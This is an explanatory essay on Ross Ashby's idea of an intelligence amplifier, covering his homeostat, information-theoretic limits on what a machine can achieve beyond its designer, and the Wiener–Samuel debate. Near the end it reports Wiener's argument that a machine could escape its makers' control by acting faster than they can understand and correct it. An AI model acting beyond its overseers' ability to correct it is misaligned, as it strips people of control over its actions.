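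It is doubtful that the employer supplies only one bit. Ashby suggests settling disputes about the amount of design in a machine by imagining that the designer has to send the instructions by telephone, and counting the information that passes. By this test, if the secretary already knows that the name must be Brown or Green, one bit tells her which, but only because somebody has already cut the 50,000 names to two. If she doesn't know, her employer has to pick out one name from 50,000, which takes 15.6 bits, as much as she uses to find the entry. One bit doesn't produce 15.6 in either case. The directory does add Green's telephone number, which her employer didn't know.

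It can also be impossible to say how much each selector contributed. Suppose a couple are choosing from 64 cars. Half of the cars cost less than £1,000, half have five seats, and only one meets both conditions. If the husband first insists on the price, he cuts 64 cars to 32, a selection of one bit. His wife then insists on five seats, which cuts 32 to one, a selection of five bits. If she goes first, she contributes one bit and he contributes five. The total is six bits either way, but each person's share depends on the order. By contrast, two motors on a crane each supply a definite number of joules, whichever one the engineer measures first.

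Selection also differs from physical power in that its source must fit the problem. Coal can lift a locomotive, lift grain or light a town, but the numbers in a telephone directory won't help anyone control a water bath. The analogy makes this easy to forget. Selection does have the advantage that using a source such as a directory doesn't use it up, as burning does coal.

### An IQ of a million

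The lack of a common unit also undermines Ashby's figure of a million for the brain-worker's IQ. According to the amplifier paper, a man's own muscles supply only about a tenth of one horsepower, so the workman's thousand horsepower is 10,000 times as much. Ashby multiplied an average IQ of 100 by that ratio to get a million.

The calculation works for horsepower because zero horsepower means no power at all. But IQ only ranks people, and its average of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are conventions. Psychologists could have chosen 500 and 100 instead. Multiplying the average by 10,000 would then give a score of five million, which is about 50,000 standard deviations above the average, whereas an IQ of a million is nearly 67,000 above it. If they had set the average at zero, multiplying it by 10,000 would leave the brain-worker average. The result depends on the choice of scale, so it doesn't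 measure the amplifier's effect.

We could use time instead, but only for tasks that people can already do. If an accountant with a machine finishes in an hour what used to take 10,000 hours, or about five working years, a ratio of 10,000 makes sense. Ashby wanted to solve problems that people can't solve at all, and those have no original time to compare with.

### What the catalogue buyer borrows

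Ashby expected readers to dismiss the example of the mains stabiliser because the buyer so obviously depends on the manufacturer's skill. He replied that a crane driver depends just as obviously on a power supply. His reply is fair from the buyer's point of view, since the stabiliser solves the buyer's problem.

It is less convincing as support for a machine that could outdo its makers. Humanity as a whole gained power when people learned to burn coal, because the energy in coal didn't come from human work, but a manufacturer's design does. A buyer who picks the stabiliser from a catalogue is drawing on other people's intelligence, and the catalogue can't list a solution that nobody has found. If a buyer could choose a cure for cancer by ticking a box, we would credit the cure to whoever had put it in the catalogue.

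Yet the stabiliser still amplifies selection when we include its designers' work. They may have made many thousands of bits of selection, but the device goes on to make billions of corrections, far faster than any of them could. In the catalogue example, the buyer therefore gains by borrowing the design, and everybody gains because one design can do the same job over and over.

### Why the thermostat gains

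Repetition also accounts for the thermostat's advantage, as the water-bath table shows. There are 27 ways to assign one of three heater settings to each of three disturbances, and only one of them always gives the right temperature. Finding it takes 4.75 bits of selection. If the disturbances are equally common and unpredictable, responding to each one by hand takes 1.58 bits. For a bath that will be disturbed only once, working out the whole rule would therefore take more selection than responding by hand. After three disturbances, both methods have required the same amount. In Ashby's example, the bath faces 400 disturbances in a year, which would take 634 bits of selection by hand. The rule still takes only 4.75 bits, so the amplification is about 133 times, and it would double if the bath ran for another year.

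By the same reasoning, Ashby's thermostat has made as much selection as went into it after 1,000 corrections, or ten days. His figure of 36 times depends on stopping the count after a year and on his assumption that 1,000 bits of selection went into the thermostat. Somebody who chose it from a catalogue of three items would select only 1.6 bits, and the same year's work would then count as an amplification of about 23,000 times.

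Before he published the example, Ashby noted in his journal that regulation benefits when the sequence of disturbances repeats, and that learning is worthwhile only when a disturbance will come again. The correct response also has to stay the same. If draughts required medium heat in June and high heat in December, the rule would need more entries and would be harder to find.

This explains much of what machines do for people, because the same procedure can solve new problems. A mechanical calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has ever multiplied before, using a procedure that its designers worked out once. In this sense, people can amplify selection for any class of problems if they know a reliable procedure and can build a machine to carry it out. Economic regulation may include many such problems, since an economy suffers similar disturbances year after year. But somebody has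 to find the right procedure before a machine can repeat it, and Ashby wanted his amplifier for problems where nobody knows the procedure.

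## How was the intelligence amplifier supposed to work?

When nobody knows a procedure for solving a problem, people can still try to solve it by trial and error. Ashby's intelligence amplifier would do this for them, making random changes to whatever had the problem until the problem was gone. Its builders would have to specify what counts as a solution, but they wouldn't have to know how to reach one.

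### Selection by equilibrium

The design in the amplifier paper has five parts. X is the system with the problem. S is a selector, which the engineer builds and connects to X. Channel G carries information from X to S, and channel U carries changes from S to X. V is a source of random variation, such as a noisy vacuum tube.

Suppose a shower has a dial with eight unmarked positions, and the water settles at a different temperature for each. Somebody who wants water between 36° and 40° fits a thermometer and a motor. Once a minute, the motor turns the dial to a new position at random, unless the thermometer reading is in that range.

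| Part | Job | In the shower |
|---|---|---|
| X | has the problem | the heater and the water |
| G | signals whether X has the wanted condition | the thermometer |
| S | goes on changing X until it does | the motor |
| U | carries the changes to X | the dial |
| V | supplies things to try | whatever picks the next position |

Ashby uses the term *resting state* for a state in which a system can stay permanently. When two systems affect each other, the whole can rest only if both parts rest, so each part has what he calls a "power of veto" over the other. If the dial is set to keep the water at 20°, the water could rest there, but the motor will move the dial within a minute. If the thermometer reads 38° while the water is heating up to 50°, the motor stops, but the water keeps getting hotter and the motor soon starts again. The whole shower can rest only if the water stays between 36° and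 40°. Ashby calls this selection by equilibrium.

Unlike the designer of a thermostat, the designer of this shower doesn't have to know that turning up the heater makes the water warmer, because the motor would work just as well if the positions on the dial were in no order. Selection happens in two stages, as with the gardener's sieve. First the designer chooses S, G and the wanted condition, and then S rejects one state of X after another without the designer's involvement.

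Ashby included V because, if S produced all the trials by itself, a critic could say that they really came from the designer, who had built S. A noisy valve produces variations that the designer never thought of, but this doesn't settle whether noise contributes any information about the answer.

He also compared the design with lifting ore out of a mine. An engineer who can't lift the ore by hand finds a process that runs down by itself, such as burning coal, and connects it to the ore so that the ore is at the top when the process finishes. The "intelligence engineer" likewise arranges for X and S to be at rest only when the problem is solved, then lets them run until they reach equilibrium. The comparison assumes that X and S will come to rest as reliably as coal burns.

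### The theorem

Ashby proves that the method works "in principle" using set theory. The proof is short, and simpler symbols are enough to follow it. Let x be the state of X, s the state of S, and v the random value from V. The signal through G is g(x), which is either *good* or *bad*. Time moves in steps, and at each step both systems change:

x becomes f(x, s)

s becomes h(s, g(x), v)

The engineer can't choose f, which describes how the world works, but does choose h. The engineer builds S so that it always changes on a bad signal and never changes on a good one. For every s and every v:

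h(s, bad, v) ≠ s

h(s, good, v) = s

The theorem is that if the whole system settles at some state (x\*, s\*), then g(x\*) = good. To prove it, suppose g(x\*) were bad. Then the next state of S would be h(s\*, bad, v), which is different from s\*, so the system would not have settled.

Ashby states the theorem slightly too strongly. He assumes only that X settles, but his proof also requires S to settle. For example, if the dial has come loose from the heater, the water stays at 15° for ever while the motor keeps turning, so X has settled in the wrong condition. The theorem holds if both systems are required to settle, as they are in the proof.

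A greater limitation is that the theorem describes where the system will be if it settles, but gives no reason to think it will. The shower dial might have no position that gives water between 36° and 40°. Or the heater might take five minutes to respond, so the motor moves the dial away from the right position before the water has warmed up. Ashby's formal version has the same weakness, because S changes at every step while the signal is bad. The engineer has to make each step long enough for a change to show its effects, which requires some knowledge of X.

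In the paper, Ashby relies on a natural tendency of systems to reach equilibrium, but he was less confident in private. Ashby (1956), in *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, noted that equilibria "must be specially fostered" and that in a random system they are "vanishingly few". If each of a system's N states leads to a state picked at random, the chance that a given state leads back to itself is 1 in N, so the system will have one resting state on average, however large it is. Building a system from parts that often rest doesn't necessarily help. The same volume contains a rule that, for parts joined independently, the chance that the whole is at rest is the product of the chances for the parts. With twenty parts that each rest half the time, that chance is less than one in a million.

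The amplifier could still work. If a suitable setting exists, and V keeps supplying it for long enough to take effect, S will eventually reach it. But the theorem sets no limit on how long this takes, so it would also hold for a machine that needed longer than the age of the universe.

### Running trials on a society

Ashby gives the example of using the amplifier to find an economic organisation that keeps to his specification for a well-run society (under 100,000 unemployed, under ten violent crimes a week, at least £500 a year per family). X is "the real economic world". The engineers build S to rest only when G signals that all three conditions hold in a resting state. Ashby admitted that this would be a formidable task in practice, but said he was concerned only with the principles.

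G would have to reduce a whole society to one signal, good or bad. Somebody would have to decide who counts as unemployed, find out about unreported violent crimes, and know the income of the poorest family in the country. If one family among millions received £499, the signal would be bad and S would go on rearranging the economy. An annual income also takes a year to measure, so each trial would have to last at least that long.

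Even a society that comfortably met the conditions would sometimes fail them by chance. Suppose that violent crimes happen independently, at an average of five a week, which is half of Ashby's limit. About one week in 31 will have ten or more. If S responded to each week's figure, it would abandon a successful arrangement after about seven months on average and start again at random. The engineers could prevent this by averaging crime over several years, but each trial would then take several years.

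U would have to carry the power to set economic policy and make people comply, as a government does. In the amplifier paper, Ashby lists questions that the answer might have to settle, including the best ratio of coal to oil production, the annual investment in heavy industry, and the difference in pay between skilled and unskilled workers. To try out answers, S would have to set these figures at random, and the population would live through every failure, which could mean a winter without coal rather than the minute of cold water that follows a bad trial in the shower.

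Some failures would also be hard to reverse. Turning the shower's dial back restores the old temperature, but returning to the old wage policy after a famine or civil war doesn't restore the old society. A disastrous trial might leave X unable to reach any acceptable state, or lead people to dismantle S. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since a system that never settles satisfies it trivially.

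Later in the paper, Ashby suggests searching in a model instead of the real system, as engineers do when they build a pilot plant before a factory. That would spare the population. But the arrangement S found would suit the country only if the model was accurate, and building an accurate model of an economy requires much of the understanding that Ashby thought people lacked. The model also wouldn't supply conditions that people had forgotten to specify. For example, a sufficiently rich police state could meet all three of Ashby's conditions.

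### The homeostat

Ashby's homeostat was a small machine that worked on this principle. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes it as four boxes, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The magnet moves a wire through a trough of water, and its position determines how much current the box sends to the other three. Those currents push the other magnets, which changes the currents that come back. With some electrical settings, all four magnets move to the centre and return there if pushed away, while with others they swing outwards faster and faster.

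When a magnet swings about 45° from the centre, a relay closes and a switch moves to its next position, which changes the settings of that box. If the magnet stays that far out, the switch keeps moving. Each switch has 25 positions, and Ashby took their values from a published table of random numbers. Four switches give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations, which the amplifier paper gives as "about 300,000". In that paper's terms, the magnets and the circuits between them are X, the relays and switches are S, and the table of random numbers is V. The wanted condition is that all four magnets are stable at the centre. Ashby called a system like this *ultrastable*, because it changes its own settings until it becomes stable.

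In one demonstration, he connected a single box to itself and then reversed the connection, so that the current pushed the magnet away from the centre. The magnet swung out, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked.

In a more impressive test, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together. He hadn't thought of this complication when he built the machine. The fibre made the system unstable, and the switches moved until they reached settings that made it stable again. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable once more, which showed that the new settings had suited the fibre.

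Ashby used an aeroplane's automatic pilot to illustrate the practical advantage of ultrastability. If somebody connects an ordinary automatic pilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it will make a small roll worse and worse until the plane crashes. An ultrastable pilot would make the same mistake at first, but the growing roll would change its settings until one of them levelled the plane. Ashby also claimed that ultrastable systems need much less design, because making an ordinary linear system of 1,000 variables stable means adjusting at least 1,000 quantities correctly, while an ultrastable one needs only about six items in its specification. That comparison leaves out the time the ultrastable system spends searching for a stable setting, during which a plane could crash.

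The homeostat attracted a lot of attention. *The Cybernetic Brain* (Pickering, 2010), a history of British cybernetics, quotes the front page of the Daily Herald for 13 December 1948: "The Clicking Brain Is Cleverer Than Man's". In Time's *The Thinking Machine*, Ashby said the homeostat really thought, at least in the sense that it acted on its own when its situation changed.

The neurophysiologist Grey Walter was less impressed by the homeostat. Pickering (2006) recounts in *The Science of the Unknowable* that Walter named it *Machina sopora*, roughly "the sleepy machine". It did nothing until something disturbed it, and then did only enough to be able to stop.

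The computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert objected in 1969 that the homeostat made too little use of its experience to be said to learn. The test with the reversed connection supports their objection. Ashby's second reversal restored the original connection, so the original setting would have worked again. But the machine had no record of that setting, and it failed three times before reaching a different one that worked.

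The demonstrations showed that a machine can find a solution its designer never specified to a problem its designer never foresaw, but not that it can solve hard problems. A single box connected to itself becomes stable as soon as the feedback has the right sign. If about half the settings have that sign, finding one takes about one bit of selection, and Ashby could have done it by hand. If only one of the 390,625 combinations had worked, finding it would have taken 18.6 bits. But in the tests with one and two boxes, the machine never needed more than four moves, so suitable settings must have been common.

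### Turing's advice

Ashby could have tested his idea without building a machine for it. In a letter of November 1946, Turing (1946) advised him to run his experiments on the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE, a digital computer that Turing was designing at the National Physical Laboratory. Turing wrote that the ACE could "try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them", and that he had been hoping to make it do so. The ACE could model any other machine with suitable instructions and no change to its design.

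Ashby built the homeostat anyway. The ACE existed only on paper in 1946, and a reduced version didn't run until 1950. But Ashby accepted Turing's point. According to a summary on Archives Hub, a catalogue of British archives, he later wrote to Turing that the homeostat was finished and that he thought the ACE could imitate it.

A physical machine did have one advantage for Ashby's purposes. Greif (2018), in *The Action of the Brain*, argues that Ashby wanted to explain how organisms adapt to their surroundings, and that a working machine in a real, variable environment is the best evidence for such an explanation. Ashby could attach the glass fibre and see what happened, whereas a programmer would first have had to write equations for how the fibre affects the magnets. But a programmer can change a simulation of four boxes into one of four thousand without building any more boxes. Researchers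 who want a machine to try out variations now usually do what Turing suggested and write a program for a general-purpose computer.

### DAMS

Ashby acknowledged in the preface to *Design for a Brain* that ultrastability was not enough for every kind of system. In the homeostat, every box affects every other, so a change that corrects one can upset the rest. Ashby later wrote in his journal that a system that corrects many reactions in this way will settle with only a certain fraction of them correct, because the more reactions it has right, the more likely the next correction is to spoil one.

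His remedy was a system whose parts are cut off from one another much of the time, so that each can adapt without disturbing the others. He called this a multistable system and tried to build one, the Dispersive and Multistable System, or DAMS. It had 100 randomly connected valves and used neon lamps where the homeostat had relays.

Ashby recorded a series of difficulties with DAMS in his notes. His card index to the journal entries about it, *Other Index 4* on ashby.info, includes the findings that the neon lamps didn't do the same job as the relays and that DAMS was "too small to show multistability". He neglected the machine from March 1953 until August 1956. In the amplifier paper he promised that building could start at once, but when it came out his own larger machine had stood idle for about three years.

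When Ashby returned to DAMS, he planned a second version using relays and worked on what it would need. The last card in his index on the first version, for an entry he made by the middle of 1959, reads "DAMS was built by an ignoramus". He concluded that a machine can accumulate adaptations only if it directs each correction fairly accurately to the component that caused the error. Machine learning researchers now call finding that component the credit assignment problem. The selector in the amplifier paper can't solve this problem because its only signal is that the whole of X is still unsatisfactory. Ashby noted that others, including Minsky, were already building machines with more discriminating feedback.

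### Beer's factory

The management theorist Stafford Beer (1926–2002) tried to apply Ashby's idea to industry. He ran a research group of more than seventy scientific staff at United Steel in Sheffield. Engineers at the time hoped to build fully automatic factories, and Beer compared such a factory to a dog whose spinal cord had been cut off from its brain. The factory would have reflexes, but it couldn't adapt if the market changed. He wanted to give it an artificial brain along the lines of Ashby's homeostat.

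Beer treated the company and its market as two systems that veto each other's states, like X and S. The brain would keep changing the company's behaviour until company and market both came to rest in an acceptable condition. *The Cybernetic Brain* describes his progress by 1960 at the Templeborough Rolling Mills, which made steel rods. His staff collected nineteen kinds of figures, such as the tons of steel bought and requested. They combined these into twelve daily measures, six about the company and six about its surroundings, and plotted them on boards in an operations room. Beer believed that machines could take over this work. But he had no machine to decide what the mill should do, so its managers played the part of the brain.

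Beer had also not decided what the brain should keep within limits at the mill. Ashby's method depends on a stated condition, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed.

Beer hoped to find a brain in nature instead of building one, since living things already adapt. He fed iron filings to water fleas so that electromagnets could influence them, but the water gradually filled with tiny magnets, which disrupted any organisation that had begun to form. He tried single-celled organisms called *Euglena*, which respond to light, but they tended to lie still. Finally, he set up a tank of pond life, including a leech, with lamps and light sensors to connect it to the outside world. In 1962, he reported that he tinkered with the tank "from time to time in the middle of the night". He took the project no further and never used a pond to run a steel mill.

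Pickering attributes the failure to Beer's practical difficulty in connecting living systems to the factory, not to a problem of principle. That seems too generous. A pond adapts to its own conditions, so by itself it could reach a stable equilibrium while the mill went bankrupt. To serve as Ashby's selector, the pond would have to be unable to settle while the mill was doing badly and able to settle once the mill was doing well. The channel G has to ensure this, and Ashby's theorem depends entirely on this condition.

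## Where does the extra selection come from?

People build Ashby's selector and choose the signal that stops it. In the amplifier paper, he imagined a critic objecting that such a device can select only what its designer made it select, so it can do no more than its designer can. Ashby thought the objection plausible enough to examine carefully. He replied with the comparison to the stoker, whose small effort releases a much larger supply of energy. But the stoker's extra energy comes from coal, and a machine that makes more correct selections than its builders put into it must also get the surplus from somewhere. Ashby named two possible sources, random noise and the machine's environment, but only the environment can provide information about the answer.

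### Lovelace's objection

The mathematician Ada Lovelace stated the classic version of the critic's argument in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing called this "Lady Lovelace's Objection" when he discussed it in 1950.

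Turing's better reply was that the objection assumes that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A programmer may understand every instruction in a program and still not know what it will produce after carrying out ten million of them. Turing also replied that machines often surprised him, but that proves little, since people who add up a bill carelessly are also surprised by the total.

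Turing also compared giving an idea to a machine with firing a neutron into an atomic pile. The disturbance dies away if the pile is small, but if the pile is large enough, the neutron starts a reaction that keeps growing. He wondered whether an idea could start a similar growing reaction in a machine, and proposed building one that would learn as a child does.

The objection remained popular. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) told Fortune readers that people still had to tell a computer "not merely what to do, but how". But these are separate requirements. Ashby specified what the homeostat had to achieve, but not which settings would achieve it.

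### A chess player that outplays its maker

Ashby connected the objection with the much older argument from design for God's existence. According to the introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, his 1952 chess paper is about that argument's supposedly self-evident premise, that a machine can't show more design than its designer put in. If that were true, the design in living things would need a designer with at least as much. A chess machine that outplayed its maker would be a counterexample, and anyone could check it by counting wins.

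Ashby let the machine look only as many moves ahead as its designer could, because winning by looking further ahead would show only that it calculates faster. If the designer can look three moves ahead, so can the machine, and it has to win by judging positions better.

Judgement matters because most games are still undecided after three moves, so the player must estimate which position is most promising. A program can do this with numbers, perhaps counting a pawn as 1, a knight as 3 and a rook as 5, and adding something for a well-protected king. If the designer chooses the numbers, they reflect how well the designer understands chess. Ashby's machine instead draws its moves and valuations from a random source, such as Brownian movement (the jittering of tiny particles as molecules hit them), and keeps whatever wins.

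Suppose a designer undervalues bishops. The machine starts with the designer's numbers, changes one at random, and plays the new version against the old. Most changes make its play worse, and the machine discards them. Eventually, a change raises the value of a bishop, and the new version wins. After many such changes, the program may judge positions better than its designer and win without looking further ahead. The designer needs to know the rules of chess, which determine who has won, but doesn't need to know what good play looks like, just as a weak player can referee a match between masters.

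Keeping the winner of a single game would be a poor method, because the worse version often wins by luck. If we ignore draws, a new version that wins 60 per cent of its games against the old one has a 40 per cent chance of losing any one game. Over 101 games, it has about a 98 per cent chance of winning the majority.

The designer still limits how well the machine can play. If the program doesn't score the arrangement of pawns, changing the value of a bishop won't fully make up for the omission. But that limit can be well above the designer's own standard of play, because listing the features that might matter is easier than knowing how much each one matters. Ashby's argument therefore refutes the claim that a machine can never outplay its designer.

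### "One iota of information"

Ashby presented the chess player at the Macy conference of March 1952. Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked with Wiener during the war on predicting aircraft paths, challenged him there about the random source. Bigelow doubted that Brownian movement could add "one iota of information" to the machine.

Bigelow was right about randomness on its own. A puzzle that Turing used in 1950 shows why. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. There are 149 candidates, so a machine that announces one at random has a 1 in 149 chance of being right. A noisier valve doesn't improve the odds, and neither does picking ten numbers and announcing the last.

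With a test added, the machine sums the digits of each number it picks, squares the sum, and rejects the number if the square doesn't equal it. It stops at 81, because 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. The test provides all 7.2 bits of selection needed to pick one number from 149.

With the test in place, counting solves this puzzle faster than random picking. A machine that counts upwards from 51 reaches the answer on its 31st try. One that picks at random takes 149 tries on average if it keeps no record of what it has tried, and 75 if it never repeats a number. But as Turing noted, random picking doesn't require the machine to keep a record, and counting can waste a lot of time if it first has to go through a long stretch of numbers without solutions.

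Noise does contribute candidates, which can include ones the designer would never have thought of. If the designer had instead given the machine a list that stopped at 80, no test could have found the answer. It's easy to mistake this variety for information because engineers measure both in bits. A noisy valve might produce a thousand random bits a second, but if they have no connection with the answer, they give no information about it.

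Ashby blurred the distinction between generating trials and rejecting the wrong ones when he answered the critic by adding a random source, a noisy valve, to the amplifier. The noise shows that the trials needn't come from the designer, but Ashby himself thought that intelligence lay in rejecting the wrong ones. Adding noise therefore doesn't answer a critic who says that the rejecting comes from the designer.

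### What genes leave to the environment

Ashby's better answer was that the machine's environment does much of the rejecting. The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* summarizes the chess paper's claim that a machine's true designer is both the person who designs it and the environment that sends it information. The chess player got its information from the results of games, and the homeostat from the swings of its magnets.

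Ashby thought that the brain acquires its abilities in the same way. ashby.info's *Chess*, a page from the index to his journal, shows that in 1951 he filed chess and evolution together under "information amplifier". In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the section on amplification in the brain comes immediately before the one on amplifying intelligence. The argument is that genes can carry only a limited amount of variety. They can use it to specify an animal's responses directly, as they largely do in insects, or to specify a brain that learns, which then acquires many more responses than the genes could have listed. In Ashby's example, a kitten's genes don't specify in detail how to catch a mouse. They give the kitten a tendency to play and the ability to learn, and it learns the finer points from mice.

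By modern figures, the human genome is far too small to specify each of the brain's connections separately. The genome has about three billion positions, each with one of four chemical letters, so it can hold at most about six billion bits. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections between its cells. Storing even one separate bit for each connection would take more than 16,000 times the genome's capacity.

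That comparison doesn't prove that learning supplies the rest. A short rule such as "connect every cell to its nearest neighbours" can settle billions of connections. Chance settles others, but this helps the kitten no more than Brownian movement helps the chess player. Better evidence for Ashby's answer is that brains acquire what suits the place where they grow up. A child who learns Japanese in Japan would have learned Portuguese if raised in Brazil. The genes would have been the same, so they can't have selected the language.

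The information in the genes also came from an environment, because animals with unsuitable genes left fewer descendants. Ashby wrote in the amplifier paper that he could have based his case on evolution just as well as on engines, since Darwinian selection and his machine have "the closest formal similarity". The comparison also counters the argument from design. Evolution has made eyes without a designer who knows how to make one. The information about which eyes worked came from the world in which animals used them.

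### The limit of 1961

By 1961, Ashby was stating the principle without mentioning random sources: selection better than chance requires "information received and processed". He wrote that intelligence, in both machines and people, can't exceed the power to receive and process information.

Ashby aimed the principle at people who thought of the brain as magical. According to the introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, he thought comparisons between clever brains and stupid computers were unfair, because the tests usually came from everyday life. Evolution and decades of learning have prepared a person for these tests, while a new computer starts with almost no preparation. Even a genius has to get information from somewhere, and someone who keeps finding right answers without any is lucky.

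With one condition added, the principle turns the objection from the designer into a theorem. Let W be some fact about the world that the answer depends on, such as which bacterium is making a patient ill. Let D be everything the designer knows and M the state of the finished machine. The *mutual information* I(W; M) is the number of bits by which knowing M reduces our uncertainty about W. If the machine gets all its information about W through the designer, then

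I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D)

Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. It remains true if we add a random source to the machine, as long as the source has no connection with W, so it confirms what Bigelow said. But that condition fails once the machine can examine the patient's blood for itself, and it may then identify a bacterium that its designer could only have guessed at. The critic is therefore right only about a machine that cannot observe and so knows only what its designer knows.

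Extra selection can also come from computation, which lets a machine surpass its designer without observing anything. The rules of chess determine whether a given move wins against every reply. By Shannon's measure, a person who knows the rules therefore has no uncertainty about the move, even if nobody could work it out in a lifetime. Similarly, the number 81 follows from Turing's question, so a machine that finds it has done some arithmetic but received no information that the questioner lacked. The word "processed" in Ashby's phrase covers this computation, but his measure counts only the information, not the work of processing it. We can therefore use the limit to show that a machine has too little information to solve a problem, but never that it has enough computing power.

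Ashby was now mostly completing his 1956 claim rather than retracting it. Near the end of the amplifier paper, he had already compared solving a problem with receiving a message. He imagined an agent who has to pick one of N objects while somebody calls out "reject" or "accept" as each object appears, and he pointed out that these signals give the agent a measurable quantity of information. In the amplifier, the signals come from X along channel G, so the 1956 design never depended on selection without a source of information.

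We do have to give up the random source as a reply to the critic, and also the phrase "information amplifier" from Ashby's journal, if we take it literally. A machine can't have more information about the state of the world than reaches it, just as a crane can't deliver more energy than its engine receives. But a designer can make a small selection that opens a large channel. Somebody who installs a camera makes a few choices, and the camera then sends in millions of bits that nobody chose. Those bits are the real equivalent of the stoker's coal. An amplifier working on Ashby's economic problem would therefore be no use without good figures about the economy, however clever its design.

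### What an observation is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, give a modern version of the limit. They ask how far a controller can reduce the uncertainty about the state of a system, and prove that

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

The terms mean the following:

- X is the state of the system before the controller acts, and C is the state of the controller, which determines what it does.
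- H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty in bits, and ΔH is the amount by which the controller's action reduces it.
- ΔH(open) is the most that a controller can achieve without observing the system. Engineers call this open-loop control. A hand brake works this way, because it does the same thing whatever the car is doing.
- ΔH(closed) is what a controller achieves when it observes the system and responds, which engineers call closed-loop or feedback control.
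- I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system and the controller, or how much the controller has found out about the system.

In words, each bit of information that a controller gathers can improve on blind control by at most one bit.

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this with a system that has two states and a controller that can reverse the state or leave it alone. An example would be a lamp in a closed room, with a button outside that switches it on if it is off and off if it is on. Suppose the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, which is one bit of uncertainty, and somebody outside wants it off. If they can't see the lamp, it will be on half the time whether or not they press the button, so ΔH(open) is zero. If they can look through a window, they gain one bit of information and can remove the whole bit of uncertainty by pressing the button only when the lamp is on.

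Touchette and Lloyd show in a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, that the same example works with a faulty sensor. If the sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, it supplies only 0.53 of a bit. Someone who relies on it will leave the lamp off 90 per cent of the time, which reduces the uncertainty by the same amount.

They also prove that a controller that can't observe the system never reduces the system's entropy more by choosing actions at random than by taking the best single action. This makes Bigelow's remark about Brownian movement a theorem. Random choice often does worse. If the lamp is already off 90 per cent of the time, leaving the button alone keeps the uncertainty at 0.47 of a bit. Tossing a coin to decide whether to press it makes the lamp equally likely to be on or off, which raises the uncertainty to a full bit.

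The open-loop term needs some care, as a more elaborate example shows. A ball is equally likely to be in any of four cups, which is two bits of uncertainty, and a machine can pull one of two levers:

| Ball starts in | Left lever moves it to | Right lever moves it to |
|---|---|---|
| cup 1 | cup 1 | cup 3 |
| cup 2 | cup 1 | cup 4 |
| cup 3 | cup 3 | cup 1 |
| cup 4 | cup 4 | cup 1 |

If the machine pulls either lever blindly, the ball ends in cup 1 half the time, and the uncertainty falls by only half a bit. If a sensor shows whether the ball is in the first two cups or the last two, which is one bit of information, the machine can pull the correct lever, and the ball always ends in cup 1. The uncertainty then falls by two bits, which is half a bit more than the sum of the blind reduction and the sensor's information.

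The extra selection arises because the lever is more effective after the machine has used its sensor. When the ball could be in any of the four cups, a lever brings only two of them together. Once the sensor has narrowed the possibilities to those two, the same lever removes all the remaining uncertainty. In their longer paper, Touchette and Lloyd therefore define the open-loop term as the most that any single action could achieve from *any* starting distribution. Here that is one bit, so the limit is two bits, which the machine reaches.

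This answers the critic more exactly than Ashby did. The open-loop term depends on the actions the designer has made available. If an electrician replaced the push-button with a switch that always turns the lamp off, nobody would need to look through the window, because the electrician would already have applied their knowledge of the wiring. The information term depends on what the machine observes after the designer has finished. A designer therefore contributes to a machine's selection but needn't supply all of it, and a single bit from the environment can increase the selection that the designer's contribution achieves.

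The theorem covers a single round of observing and acting. Touchette and Lloyd left it to future work to study controllers that remember and learn. Like the entropy version of Ashby's law, the theorem doesn't account for whether the outcome is the desired one. Within those limits, it supports Ashby's view of regulation. Girolami and colleagues note that control theorists later derived the law of requisite variety independently of him.

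### What counts as surpassing the maker

Ashby's machine existed mostly on paper, but by 1960 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a working program that learned to play checkers. Wiener and Samuel disagreed in the journal Science over what such programs showed.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. He pointed to checkers programs that used the record of earlier games to adjust the weight they gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they were clearly better than the people who had programmed them. Wiener credited the programs with originality in their tactics and even in the detailed weighting of their strategy.

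Wiener meant speed as well as skill. He thought a machine could escape its makers' control without being more intelligent than they were, just by working faster. He accepted that people may be unable to build a machine whose parts they could never understand. But understanding takes time, and a machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out what it is doing. People could correct it in theory, but in practice they would be too late. He compared this with a driver who sees a wall but brakes only after the car has hit it.

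Samuel replied in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage, in which he insists that a machine has no will and that, apart from malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel's claim was about purpose. He can't have meant that a program never plays better than its author, since his own program was the standard example of one that did. Samuel (1981) made this clearer two decades later, in comments on an earlier and calmer paper that Wiener wrote in 1952. He still agreed with Wiener that the danger of machines comes from human "stupidities and shortcomings" and not from an independent will. He called Wiener's later worries "almost paranoid". But he also thought Wiener had underestimated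 computers, which he expected to take over many tasks that people had done.

Wiener and Samuel therefore meant different things by a machine surpassing its makers. Wiener meant that it performs better than they do, or acts faster than they can understand and correct. Samuel thought it would have to form aims that didn't come from them. A program that beats its author every time, but whose only goal is the one its author gave it, to win, fits Wiener's description but not Samuel's.

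They do disagree about the slogan that nothing comes out of a machine that people haven't put in. If it means that a machine needs information from some source, it is close to Ashby's limit of 1961 and gives no reason to think that a machine can't do more than its programmer. If it means that everything has to come from the programmer, Samuel's checkers program refutes it. Samuel wrote the rule for adjusting the weights, but he didn't choose the final weights, which depended on the games.

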